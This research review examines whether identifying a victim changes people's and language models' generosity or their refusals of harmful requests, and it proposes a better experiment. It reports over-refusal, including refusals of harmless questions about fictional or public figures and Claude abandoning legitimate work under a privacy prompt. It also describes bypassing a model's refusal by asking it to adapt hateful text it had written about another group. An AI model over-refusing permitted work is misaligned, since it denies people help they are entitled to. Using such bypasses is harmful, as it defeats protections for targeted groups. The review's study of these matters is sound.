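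| Time allowed | Concrete victim | Abstract victim |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| No limit | 29.3% | 20.4% |

The time limit made no reliable difference for either kind of victim. People cheated more when the victim was concrete (another player who would lose money) than when the victim was abstract. Cheng and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.62 (*p* = 0.045), which matches the gap among people with no time limit, although their full statistical model narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.058). When the two time conditions are pooled, 115 of 382 people cheated a concrete victim and 83 of 382 cheated an abstract one (*p* ≈ 0.008). So the reversal is probably not due to chance, even though nobody predicted it.

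This result may come from the design of the game, however. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot made the task feel like a contest, in which trying to win seems acceptable. The payments could also have encouraged cheating. A player who honestly reported a one would get one yuan and leave six for a stranger, so some people may have cheated to avoid an unfair result. The other player was also hardly a vivid victim. On a five-point scale, people in the concrete condition rated the harm to others at 2.92, compared with 2.31 in the abstract condition, where there was no one to harm.

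The cheating experiments give some support to the idea that people treat identifiable victims better, but not when the victim is a rival. Yam and Reynolds varied identifiability most directly. Their result needs a large preregistered replication, particularly because comparable findings on donations mostly failed to replicate in studies of that kind.

### Harm as punishment

Nobody in the experiments described so far had done anything to deserve harm. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005), whose earlier experiments were about generosity, found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than unidentified ones, even when identification revealed nothing meaningful about them.

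In *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, Blanke and Twardawski describe a game in which players could share money with their group, which benefited everyone, or keep it. Those who had shared could then spend some of their own money to punish those who had not. They punished more when the experimenters had identified the selfish player, and the anger they reported mediated the difference. Small and Loewenstein proposed that identifying someone strengthens whatever people already feel about them, so it would increase help when people feel sympathy and harm when they feel anger.

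Later studies have not consistently found harsher treatment. Blanke and Twardawski review several in which identification helped the offender:

- Baron and Ritov (2009) expected people to punish identified offenders more, and found that they wanted to punish them less.
- Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues (2017) found more lenient punishment of identified people for minor offences, such as littering in a park.
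- Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019) asked about accusations of sexual harassment. People judged identified offenders more favourably and were less supportive of disciplinary action or criminal charges.

Blanke and Twardawski think the results depend on who is punishing. In Small and Loewenstein's game, the punishers had lost out because of the selfish player, while in the three studies above they were onlookers. Victims tend to focus on the harm and feel angry. Onlookers pay more attention to the offender's reasons, and may feel more empathy once he is identified. In a 2011 study by Kogut, people who imagined themselves as the victim wanted harsher punishment for an identified offender, while people who took no side wanted a milder one.

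This explanation fits the earlier findings, but Blanke and Twardawski devised it after seeing them, so it needs to be tested on new data. They planned a study in which participants read about a pickpocket, either named and pictured or unidentified, who had robbed them or someone else. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, accepted the plan for a peer-review scheme before any data existed.

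The most plausible reading of these studies is that identifying a victim has no fixed effect on people's willingness to harm them. It may restrain people from harming someone they consider innocent, and make them harsher towards someone they blame, especially for wronging them personally. This hypothesis is pieced together from separate experiments, and identification does not always protect an innocent person. Conry-Murray notes that in the harassment study, people judged victims more negatively when they could identify them, particularly if the victims were women.

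The other complication comes from conflicts between groups. *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups* (Ritov and Kogut, 2017) describes earlier research in which people were more generous to a member of the opposing group when they could identify that person, and less generous to an identified member of their own group. Belonging to the opposing group may therefore not count as blame in the way that a personal offence does, although one might expect identifying an opponent to increase hostility. These were also decisions about giving, which may differ from decisions about harm for the reasons above.

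Blame matters for experiments on language models because users who name a target often have a grievance against them. A user who wants to humiliate Helen Marsh may add that she lied to get the choir solo, but there is little to accuse "someone in the choir" of. Matched prompts should therefore include the same accusation, or none, whether or not they name her. If the human findings carry over at all, whose side the model takes also matters. A chatbot is an onlooker to the quarrel, which would favour leniency towards Helen, but its only account of her behaviour comes from the user who feels wronged.

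## Do language models favour identified victims when giving aid?

Studies of whether language models share the human tendency to favour identified victims have mostly asked the models to give money, not to hurt anyone. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), by far the largest, ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine developers and collected 51,955 usable answers.

In the first experiment, each prompt told the model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate some of it to Save the Children, in whole dollars. Some prompts also described one hungry child, such as seven-year-old Rokia in Mali, while others gave figures about food shortages in several African countries. Raiyan adapted both texts from Small and colleagues' letters to donors but left out the photograph. As in the letters, only the text about the child includes a promise that the gift will change a life.

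On average, models gave $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones (Cohen's *d* = 0.223). Raiyan concludes that the effect is about twice as strong in models as in people, for whom Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis put it at about 0.1 before correction for publication bias and almost zero after. However, an appendix reports the results separately by temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. The effect was 0.243 at a temperature of 0 but only 0.096 at 0.7, the setting used for about three-quarters of the answers. The typical effect in models may therefore be no larger than the uncorrected estimate for people.

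The models also differed so much that the average describes few of them. Eight gave reliably more to identified victims, two gave reliably more to statistical victims, and six showed no reliable difference. Two of those six, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave the full $5 every time, so their results could not reveal a preference. The table shows eight of the 16 models.

| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | *d*, all answers | *d* at temperature 0 | *d* at temperature 0.7 |
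|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
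| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

### How much evidence is behind each score?

Two of the models with the most extreme scores favoured different types of victim at different temperatures. GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured statistical victims at temperature 0 and strongly favoured identified ones at 0.7, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Kimi K2.5 has the highest score, but it gave only 35 answers. It has no score at 0.7 because its answers didn't vary.

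Even the models with a full 130 answers provide less evidence than that number suggests. Raiyan used five versions of each text and gave each one to every model 13 times, three times at the lower temperature and ten at the higher. At both temperatures, each of these models' average gift is an exact multiple of 20 cents, as it would be if the model gave the same whole-dollar answer every time it saw a given text. Repeated answers would then add no evidence, so a model's score may be based on only five children and five paragraphs of figures.

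Claude Opus 4.6's score of −0.30 is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), even though the calculation seems to count every repeat as a separate observation. At a temperature of 0, the score is exactly what it would be if Claude had given $3 in response to every text except one about a single child, for which it gave $2. At 0.7, the average amounts were equal. These results are weak evidence for Raiyan's suggestion that Anthropic trained the model towards "utilitarian fairness".

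Small changes in wording are a known problem in this kind of research. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could shift when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements no longer held.

It is also unclear whether Raiyan measured the models' own generosity or their predictions of human generosity. In nine of the ten experiments, a system prompt told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction is predicting what a human donor would do. The letters about Rokia are famous, and training data probably includes many descriptions of how people responded to them. A large effect could therefore mean that a model is reproducing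 findings from the psychology literature, or at least those published before the failed replications.

Models may also behave differently when a test is easy to recognise. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the appeals were identical except for the names, models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When each name came with a different story, which made the comparison harder to notice, the gap was $121. Every claimant had a name, so the study did not test statistical victims, but it suggests that an obvious experiment can miss preferences that would appear in ordinary use.

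### Is the name what matters?

The first experiment compared a whole story with a set of figures, so it can't show which part of the story mattered. Another of Raiyan's experiments, with 6,148 answers, described one sick child at six levels of detail. The first level was just "a child". The next four added her age, her sex, her name (Rokia) and her home town, one at a time. The last gave a full story, in which Rokia wears her hair in two braids, used to help her mother carry water, and now weighs only 28 pounds.

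Adding the child's age raised the average gift by $0.38, more than any other step. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and only the full story brought it back up, to $3.62. If the six descriptions appeared equally often, the overall average of $3.46 implies that "a child" received between $3.20 and $3.50 on average. So a girl described by age, name and home town received about as much as "a child", or slightly less.

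The models' greater generosity evidently did not come from the name alone. Kogut and Ritov found something similar in people, whose offers did not reliably increase when they learned a child's name but saw no picture. A request to harm Helen Marsh at 14 Mill Lane is closer to the fifth description than the sixth, because it gives a name and a place but usually no sympathetic story.

Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of facts makes a child look like a data point instead of a person, but the experiment doesn't test this. The dip could also occur because the name and town reveal that the child is foreign to the American audience that many models may assume. In another experiment, models gave an average of $4.08 to Emily from Appalachia and $3.80 to Rokia from Mali, although most of that difference came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Repeating the six descriptions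 with an American child would show whether the child's nationality explains the dip.

It is also unclear why the full story succeeded. It makes Rokia more of an individual, but it also describes her weight as far below what is healthy for her age, which is a reason to think she needs more help. Raiyan makes a similar point about the earlier steps, since being seven and being a girl may both suggest vulnerability. A fairer test would leave out her weight and add personal details unrelated to need, such as her braids.

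### One victim or many

Raiyan also adapted Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one child with eight. A full description raised the average gift to a single child from $3.33 to $3.59 (*d* = 0.25) and the average gift to a group of eight from $3.13 to $3.59 (*d* = 0.38). This is the study's most convincing evidence that describing victims matters, because the illness and treatment were the same with and without the description. In Kogut and Ritov's original experiment, identification raised people's offers only for the single child, whereas here it raised gifts to the group at least as much.

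Models also rated their own distress and empathy, and Raiyan estimates that distress accounted for 27% of the effect and empathy for 6%. These ratings are hard to interpret because the model gave them after the donation, in the same reply, and may have made them fit the amount it had already given.

The average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. Giving less as more people starve is hard to justify, although giving the same amount might be reasonable, since $5 buys as much food in a large crisis as in a small one. Still, the number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in gifts. The single child also had a name and an age, while the larger groups were anonymous.

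The experiment with Emily produced much larger effects than the others, with *d* between 0.99 and 1.26. The model was asked to contribute to "the medical treatment described below". The texts about Emily and Rokia described a child in treatment whose life was in danger, but the statistical texts described poverty and illness across a region and didn't mention a particular treatment. A model might reasonably give less when it isn't clear what the money would pay for. The difference between these effects and the first experiment's 0.223 suggests that the choice of comparison text can matter more than whether the victim is identified.

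### Can instructions remove the preference?

Thinking deliberately seemed to weaken people's sympathy for Rokia. The nearest equivalent in a language model is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to work through a problem in writing before answering. Raiyan tried three versions of it.

| What the model had to think through | Identified victim | Statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
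| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the donation's impact and the best use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The general instruction to think step by step nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan proposes that each sentence of reasoning reinforces the emotional tone of the one before, but acknowledges that nobody has checked this against what the models wrote. A simpler explanation is that the child's letter promises that Rokia's life will improve, which gives a model something to cite when it has to consider the impact of its donation, while the figures contain nothing comparable. It is also unclear how much the models reasoned before deciding, because the required format put the donation on the first line and the explanation on the last.

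When models reasoned about lives saved per dollar, they no longer favoured identified victims. Their gifts to statistical victims rose by 40 cents and their gifts to identified victims by 15 cents. In Small and colleagues' experiments, people who learned about the identifiable victim effect became more consistent only by giving less, so the models did better on this point. However, an instruction to maximise total welfare more or less gives the model its conclusion.

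Raiyan taught some models about the effect, using the same kind of lesson that Small and colleagues gave to donors. The models then gave 18 cents less to statistical victims and the same amount to identified ones. Raiyan describes this as a close replication of the human result, but it is the reverse, because the lesson reduced people's gifts to Rokia, an identified victim.

The lesson almost certainly strengthened the preference for identified victims, although the paper's figures conflict. In the text, the gap between gifts to the two kinds of victim widens from $0.36 to $0.54 after the lesson, but in a summary table of remedies the effect falls from a *d* of 0.35 to 0.19. The text's figures agree with the changes in the two averages, since a gap has to widen if the larger gift stays the same and the smaller one shrinks. The table seems to contain the wrong number, as 0.19 is also the size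 of the drop in gifts to statistical victims.

The models had correctly identified the effect in 94.5% of cases when asked about it, although the question named the effect and "yes" was an easy answer. The effect was 0.35 and 0.30 after two neutral descriptions of the research, and 0.27 after a blunter message that the preference was irrational and the model should be consistent. The differences between the three were not significant.

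Raiyan also lists side-by-side comparison as a remedy that halves the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. But the second figure compares gifts after reading about Rokia alone with gifts after reading about both causes, so it doesn't measure a preference between them. When models had to divide $5, they gave an average of $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund for the wider crisis, and kept about $1.31. (These averages add up to $5.06, and rounding can't explain the difference.) Models evidently still favoured the identified child when they saw both causes at once.

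The type of question models answered before donating had a clearer effect. They gave identified victims $2.84 after arithmetic questions and $3.35 after questions about their feelings, while gifts to statistical victims barely changed. But every model answered one type or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the arithmetic questions reduced the preference for identified victims or the questions about feelings increased it.

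### Does training create the preference?

Raiyan's main explanation is that instruction tuning strengthens the effect, because human raters reward answers that sound caring. The best evidence is that the effect was 0.47 in the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.38 in the instruction-tuned version.

The two versions differ much less when the gap is measured in dollars. The base model gave $3.11 to identified victims and $2.25 to statistical ones, a gap of 86 cents. The tuned model gave $5.00 and $4.01, a gap of 99 cents. The tuned model's *d* is much higher mainly because its answers varied less. So tuning mostly made Llama more generous and more predictable, and hardly increased its preference for identified victims. That preference might have grown more if the tuned model had not already reached the $5 limit.

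No other pair of models in the study isolates the effect of tuning. The tuned version of the smaller Llama 3 8B always gave $5, and its base version often failed to answer in the required format. Raiyan also notes that GPT-OSS-120B showed a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B, and suggests that the larger model has "greater affective alignment depth". But those models differ in size, and OpenAI trained both to follow instructions.

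Research on other biases gives the explanation mixed support. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that three well-known biases in reasoning and choice were stronger in instruction-tuned models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that chat models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing in moral dilemmas. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, they concluded that this bias probably came from training the models as chatbots.

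A more direct experiment suggests the opposite. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned each of two base models on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. This suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, though tuning reduced some of them in one of the models. Swapping instruction data in the same way could test whether a preference for identified victims comes from stories in the pretraining text or from what raters reward later.

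Raiyan's other explanation is that the effect reverses in reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1 fit this explanation, but GPT-OSS-120B does not. Although Raiyan groups it with the heavily instruction-tuned models, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it and GPT-OSS-20B as "open-weight reasoning models" trained with techniques similar to those used for o3, an earlier reasoning model. GPT-OSS-120B had an effect of 1.55, the second highest in the study, and GPT-OSS-20B had no reliable effect.

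The claim is also hard to reconcile with the chain-of-thought results. If reasoning in writing strengthens the preference, models that reason by default should show more of it. The GPT-OSS models would allow a better test, because users can set their reasoning to low, medium or high. Running the donation experiment at all three levels would vary the amount of reasoning without changing anything else about the model.

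### Do models think better of victims?

A preference for identified victims might partly reflect a broader sympathy for anyone who has been harmed. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether models rate people as more moral after someone wrongs them. In one scenario, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, so the damage is not evidence about her character.

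All five models nevertheless rated Lucia more highly when the classmate broke the iPad. The increase ranged from 0.5 points on a nine-point scale for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.7. Liu cites an increase of 0.5 in people. Each model's figure is the average of about ten answers to a single scenario, so the ranking of the models is not reliable, but the increase in all five is some evidence of a real tendency.

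A second scenario involved a sexual assault. In the human research that Liu used as a benchmark, people rated the victim 0.9 points lower if she had at first consented to intimacy. Liu reports that no model rated her lower for this. However, only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for both versions, and both gave her the maximum of nine each time. The other three models never gave a usable rating for the version without initial consent.

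Liu varied whether Lucia was a victim but not whether she was identifiable, since she is named either way. The result may not apply to harmful requests, where the user often blames the target.

Models seem sensitive to blame. Lukk varied why people needed money, for example because an employer had laid them off or because they had missed shifts through drinking. The reason affected the models' decisions roughly ten times as much as the race or gender that a name suggested. Like people, the models favoured those who were not at fault.

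Sympathy may also have little influence when a rule determines the answer. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories of hardship had almost no effect on eight models that had to apply fixed rules. Raiyan's models could choose any sum from nothing to $5 without breaking a rule, so a sad story had much more room to influence them.

### Why giving is a poor guide to harming

None of these studies measured whether a model would help hurt someone. Every possible donation was acceptable, so the models had nothing to refuse. Unlike donation prompts, harmful requests also trigger what a model learned in refusal training. A model could favour identified victims when giving aid and still refuse every request for a cruel message, whether or not the request named the victim.

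The prompts in the donation studies also present the victim as an innocent person in need. A user who wants to humiliate Helen Marsh has no reason to describe her that way. If donations rise because of the sympathetic story rather than the name, a name in a hostile request may have no effect, or it may affect the model for other reasons, such as what it suggests about the user's intentions.

Raiyan published the donation results in April 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark from October, includes the identifiable victim effect, but it tests whether models can spot news stories that use one person's suffering in place of wider evidence. A model might pass that test and still favour the person in the story, since the models Raiyan tested usually recognised the effect by name but showed it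 anyway.

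## Do models refuse more often when told who would be harmed?

A limited search of research preprints found no study that tests this directly by giving a model the same harmful request with and without a named victim and counting the refusals, so the evidence is partial. Some studies make a similar comparison but also change something else, such as the number of victims or the kind of information the user wants. Others always name a target and vary only which one, and research on personalised disinformation mostly varies the audience.

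### A customer with a number

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the missing experiment in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They tested whether AI agents (models that can open files and run code) would identify the people behind anonymous records. Each test had two tables of ten people, such as a shop's purchase history with customer numbers and an anonymous log of reviews. Exactly one person appeared in both. In one version, the user asked the agent to find any customer who was in both tables. In another, the user gave a customer number, such as CUST-2847, and asked the agent to find that customer in the anonymous table. Both versions used the same tables and involved the same harm, one person's loss of anonymity.

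A customer number makes someone an identified victim even without a name, much as the numbers drawn from a bag did in Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment. Ko and colleagues tested each model on 60 cases in each version, 20 for each of three kinds of data.

| Model | Refusals, no customer singled out | Refusals, one customer singled out |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
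| Claude 4.5 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

OpenAI's two models refused more often when a customer was singled out, and Anthropic's refused less often. The counts are too small to settle much. Only the o4-mini result would be unusual if the customer number made no difference (*p* ≈ 0.03), and one such result is less surprising among three models. Five of GPT-5's seven refusals involved data about places and times. Ko and colleagues suggest that a specific target combined with locations resembles surveillance, which safety training discourages. This explanation is plausible but rests on 20 cases.

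The requests also differed in more than their target. In the example Ko and colleagues print, the user who gives no number wants to check for fraud in general, while the user who gives one suspects that customer of posting fake reviews. That suspicion might make the request look more legitimate or more like a vendetta.

In any case, the extra refusals did little to protect anyone. When the user singled out a customer, o4-mini's success at finding the person rose from about half of the cases to 72%, Claude's rose from 92% to 98%, and GPT-5's stayed at 85%. (Success partly measures ability, since it is easier to look for one customer than for any of ten.)

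Ko and colleagues then added a system prompt that told the agents to protect anonymity and gave a request to find a particular customer as an example of what to refuse. Claude and GPT-5 almost stopped identifying people, whether or not the user singled out a customer. But Claude also completed much less of the legitimate work. Its completion rate fell from 99% to 45% when the user singled out a customer, and from 98% to 82% when the user did not. GPT-5's rate fell by only about five points in either case. A specific target can therefore make a model over-refuse when its instructions stress privacy, although the example in these instructions closely matched the user's request.

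### Which group is the target?

There is much better evidence that refusals depend on which group a request targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted 41 groups into each of 800 templates for demeaning requests, such as an essay on why some group should not hold important jobs. They sent all 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off and on.

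| Attribute | Most refused | Least refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Religion | Jews, followed by Muslims | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexuals |

The models refused more often when the target was a marginalised group, except for gender in GPT-4o, where the groups did not differ reliably. The size of the gaps varied a lot. Cramér's *V* measures this size on a scale from 0, if the group makes no difference to the response, to 1, if it fully determines it. Khorramrouz and Levy's test statistics for gender convert to a *V* of about 0.33 in Llama and 0.04 in GPT-4o. In Gemini, *V* rises from 0.19 with the filter off to 0.28 with it on, even though Khorramrouz and Levy found that the filter hardly changed the overall mix of responses. They ran each prompt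 only once, so the difference between the two Gemini settings needs to be confirmed with repeat runs.

This experiment varied the target group but always named one. Without requests that named no group for comparison, it can't show whether mentioning Mexicans makes models refuse more, mentioning Americans makes them refuse less, or both.

Khorramrouz and Levy also combined groups, which offers a small test of whether a narrower target changes refusal rates. "Mexican transgender men" is a narrower target than either "Mexicans" or "transgender men", but models typically refused requests targeting a combined group at a rate between those for the two broader groups. When models often refused requests targeting one group but not the other, the rate for the combination was usually close to that of the more protected group. GPT-4o refused requests for a few combinations more often than for either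 group alone. Overall, though, the models seem to have responded to the labels themselves and not to how few people the labels covered.

Refusals also varied in length. Khorramrouz and Levy compared only prompts that a model had refused for every group within an attribute, such as gender, and found that models wrote longer refusals when the target was men than when it was any other gender. GPT-4o's refusals averaged 111 tokens (words or parts of words) for prompts about gender but 20 for prompts about nationality, while Llama's averaged 13 to 16 across gender, nationality and religion. So even if a model refuses prompts about two groups equally often, it may explain its refusals for one group and give only a single line for the other.

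The protection was also easy to bypass. Khorramrouz and Levy gave Llama text it had written about one group and asked it to adapt the text to a group it had refused to target. Llama did so in about 90% of cases. Two annotators judged the results and often disagreed about which few attempts had failed, partly because some of the adapted texts were milder than the originals.

A request can also specify who is attacking the victim. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes by one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for a wealthy person's joke about a poor person than for the reverse. The gap for the same pair was 58.8 points for GPT-4o and 3.8 for Grok 4. These are the largest gaps in the wealth category, so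 they overstate the typical difference.

Kim and colleagues also made 13,200 requests that specified the target of a joke but not who was telling it. Compared with these requests, specifying a blind joke-teller lowered refusals by an average of 15.6 points, while specifying a straight joke-teller raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points. Whether a model refuses a joke about a group therefore depends partly on who appears to be telling it. An experiment on named victims would have to describe the person causing the harm identically in every version of a request, or leave that person out of all of them.

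Both studies used models that are now old. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 newer models on requests to gain power or take it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the user and the target. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Models were slightly more likely to help when Americans or their allies would lose power, mostly because they refused least often when the target was American. This agrees with Khorramrouz and Levy's ranking. The smaller gaps may not mean that newer models are fairer, because these requests involved no demeaning content and no harmful or illegal methods.

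A personal name often suggests gender, nationality or religion. If naming Helen Marsh as the victim changes a model's refusal rate, the reason might be that her name sounds like a British woman's, and a different name could have a different effect.

### One victim or a whole society

Martorell and colleagues also varied how many people would lose power. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a society. Refusals also rose with the size of the target when the user wanted the target to lose power but would gain none. Refusals did not rise reliably in a control set of requests that models often refuse for other reasons, so a general reluctance to discuss large groups can't easily explain the result.

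This is the opposite of what one would expect if a single victim restrained a model more than a large number did. But taking power from a whole society is also a much more serious act than taking a colleague's job. The scenarios for individuals and societies also used different stories, and the individuals were unnamed. The result shows that models respond to the scale of a harm, but it is little evidence of how identifying a victim affects them. Models also became noticeably more likely to refuse a power grab against one person when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

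A fair test of naming has to keep the number of victims constant. This is hard because a request about "the choir" has dozens of potential victims, while a request about Helen Marsh has one.

### Public, private and fictional people

Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because of the name in it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The models refused in 3.3% of the 156,486 answers. Within each language, the requests differed only in the name, and the refusals clustered around certain names. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often for Chinese figures than for others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often for people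 from the United States and other developed countries.

Counting all of these refusals as the model declining to cause harm would misrepresent the effect of naming a person. Some of them came from outside the model. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned an error message, which suggests that a separate filter had blocked the exchange. Gemini refused much less in a run with the filters off, though that run also used a different version of the model. GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave the same stock reply to questions about different people. In other refusals, the model said it didn't know who the person was, which may have been true.

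XSTest's harmless privacy questions seemed to show that models mishandle questions about fictional people in particular. GPT-4 refused far more questions about fictional characters than about public entities, as did other models. Counting partial refusals, Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 12% of the questions about public entities and 80% of those about fictional characters. For a small Mistral model with a safety prompt, the rates were 0% and 48%.

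However, the two sets of questions also differed in the information requested. In Röttger and colleagues' examples, the public questions are about the address of the White House and Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth, while the fictional ones are about Jason Bourne's Instagram password and James Bond's social security number. Passwords and social security numbers are sensitive whoever they belong to. The gap may therefore be due more to the information than to the person, so it is weak evidence that models are more protective of fictional people.

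The problem has also largely gone away. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran XSTest's questions on six recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the 250 safe prompts, or one to seven prompts each. Jordan doesn't break the refusals down by category, but even if all seven concerned fictional characters, the refusal rate on the 25 fictional questions would be 28%, about half of GPT-4's rate.

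Recent models can still be overcautious about real people. *ToolSmith* (2026) found that GPT-5 refused to answer questions about who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. Because of these refusals, GPT-5 scored lower than Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on some benchmarks.

Yet the same model can give out private information too readily. *aiXamine* (2026) tested whether models would disclose email addresses from the archive of Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. GPT-4o mostly did not, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 and several versions of Grok disclosed far more. Some of the difference may reflect ability, because company email addresses often follow a pattern that a capable model can guess.

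Defamation has had less attention. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tested whether the open model it describes would invent a lawsuit or false biographical details about private people. The model refused the vast majority of attempts, and most of its other responses carried disclaimers or didn't clearly point to a real person. Results varied a lot across languages and names, so a test that uses a single name could easily mislead.

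The search found no study that compares public, private and invented targets of the same harassment or defamation. It didn't cover sexualised images, so a comparison of that kind may exist. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, classes a response as unacceptable if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation. The same falsehood is acceptable if it concerns a fictional character or someone who died at least 25 years ago. These rules are a standard for grading responses, so they provide no evidence of how models actually behave.

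### Designing the missing experiment

A better experiment would start with a set of base requests and write every one of them in several versions. Four features would vary.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Target | Nobody in particular, a group, an unnamed individual, a named person, a named person with an address and a time |
| Type of harm | Harassment, threats, defamation, exposure of private information, sexualised images |
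| Stated hostility | None, or a line expressing anger |
| Purpose | Harmful, or a harmless counterpart |

Including an unnamed individual is essential for separating the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of naming one. Ideally, the address and the time would also vary separately.

Some requests are harmful only if they target a real person. A false story about an invented person defames no one, and a sexualised picture of an invented adult violates no one's consent. A model that starts refusing these requests when the user names a real person is making a sensible distinction, and the rise in refusals would not show that names make it cautious in general. Requests for private information are also hard to compare, because a user who writes "Find Helen Marsh's phone number" is asking for a fact, while a user who names nobody can only ask for a method. Harassment and threats allow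 the cleanest comparison, because a threatening letter can do damage whether or not the user reveals who will receive it. The experimenters should therefore report each type of harm separately.

The hostile line has to fit every version of the request, so it can't accuse a specific person. "I'm still furious about last week" works with all five targets and with a harmless request to write somebody a birthday message. Testing each target with and without the line would show whether a name raises refusals only when the user sounds angry or also when the request is calm.

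The harmless counterparts matter because any mention of identity can make some models refuse more. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on harmless classification tasks, telling them to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black person or a Muslim. When models rated how offensive a text was, adding such a persona raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate by 14 points and Qwen1.5 32B's by 17. Black and white personas both produced many refusals, so any mention of race may have triggered them. The personas described the model's role rather than a victim, but naming a victim could also raise refusals whether or not the request is harmful.

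Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also found that the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and that personas mattered less in more capable models. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.4% for a logic task to 14.7% for rating offensiveness. They used nine paraphrases of each prompt and warn that researchers can mistake an effect of their wording for an effect of the persona. The missing experiment would need several paraphrases for the same reason. It would also need many names, spread evenly across the types of harm, and a neutral control such as a named sender.

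A smaller follow-up could make the same request about a private person, a public figure and a fictional character, changing only the target, which XSTest's questions don't do. The private people's names should be invented but ordinary-sounding, so that the experimenters don't generate abuse about a real private person.

### How many prompts would it take?

Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests without a name and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 55%. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Those two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, the number of prompts needed in each condition is

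*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

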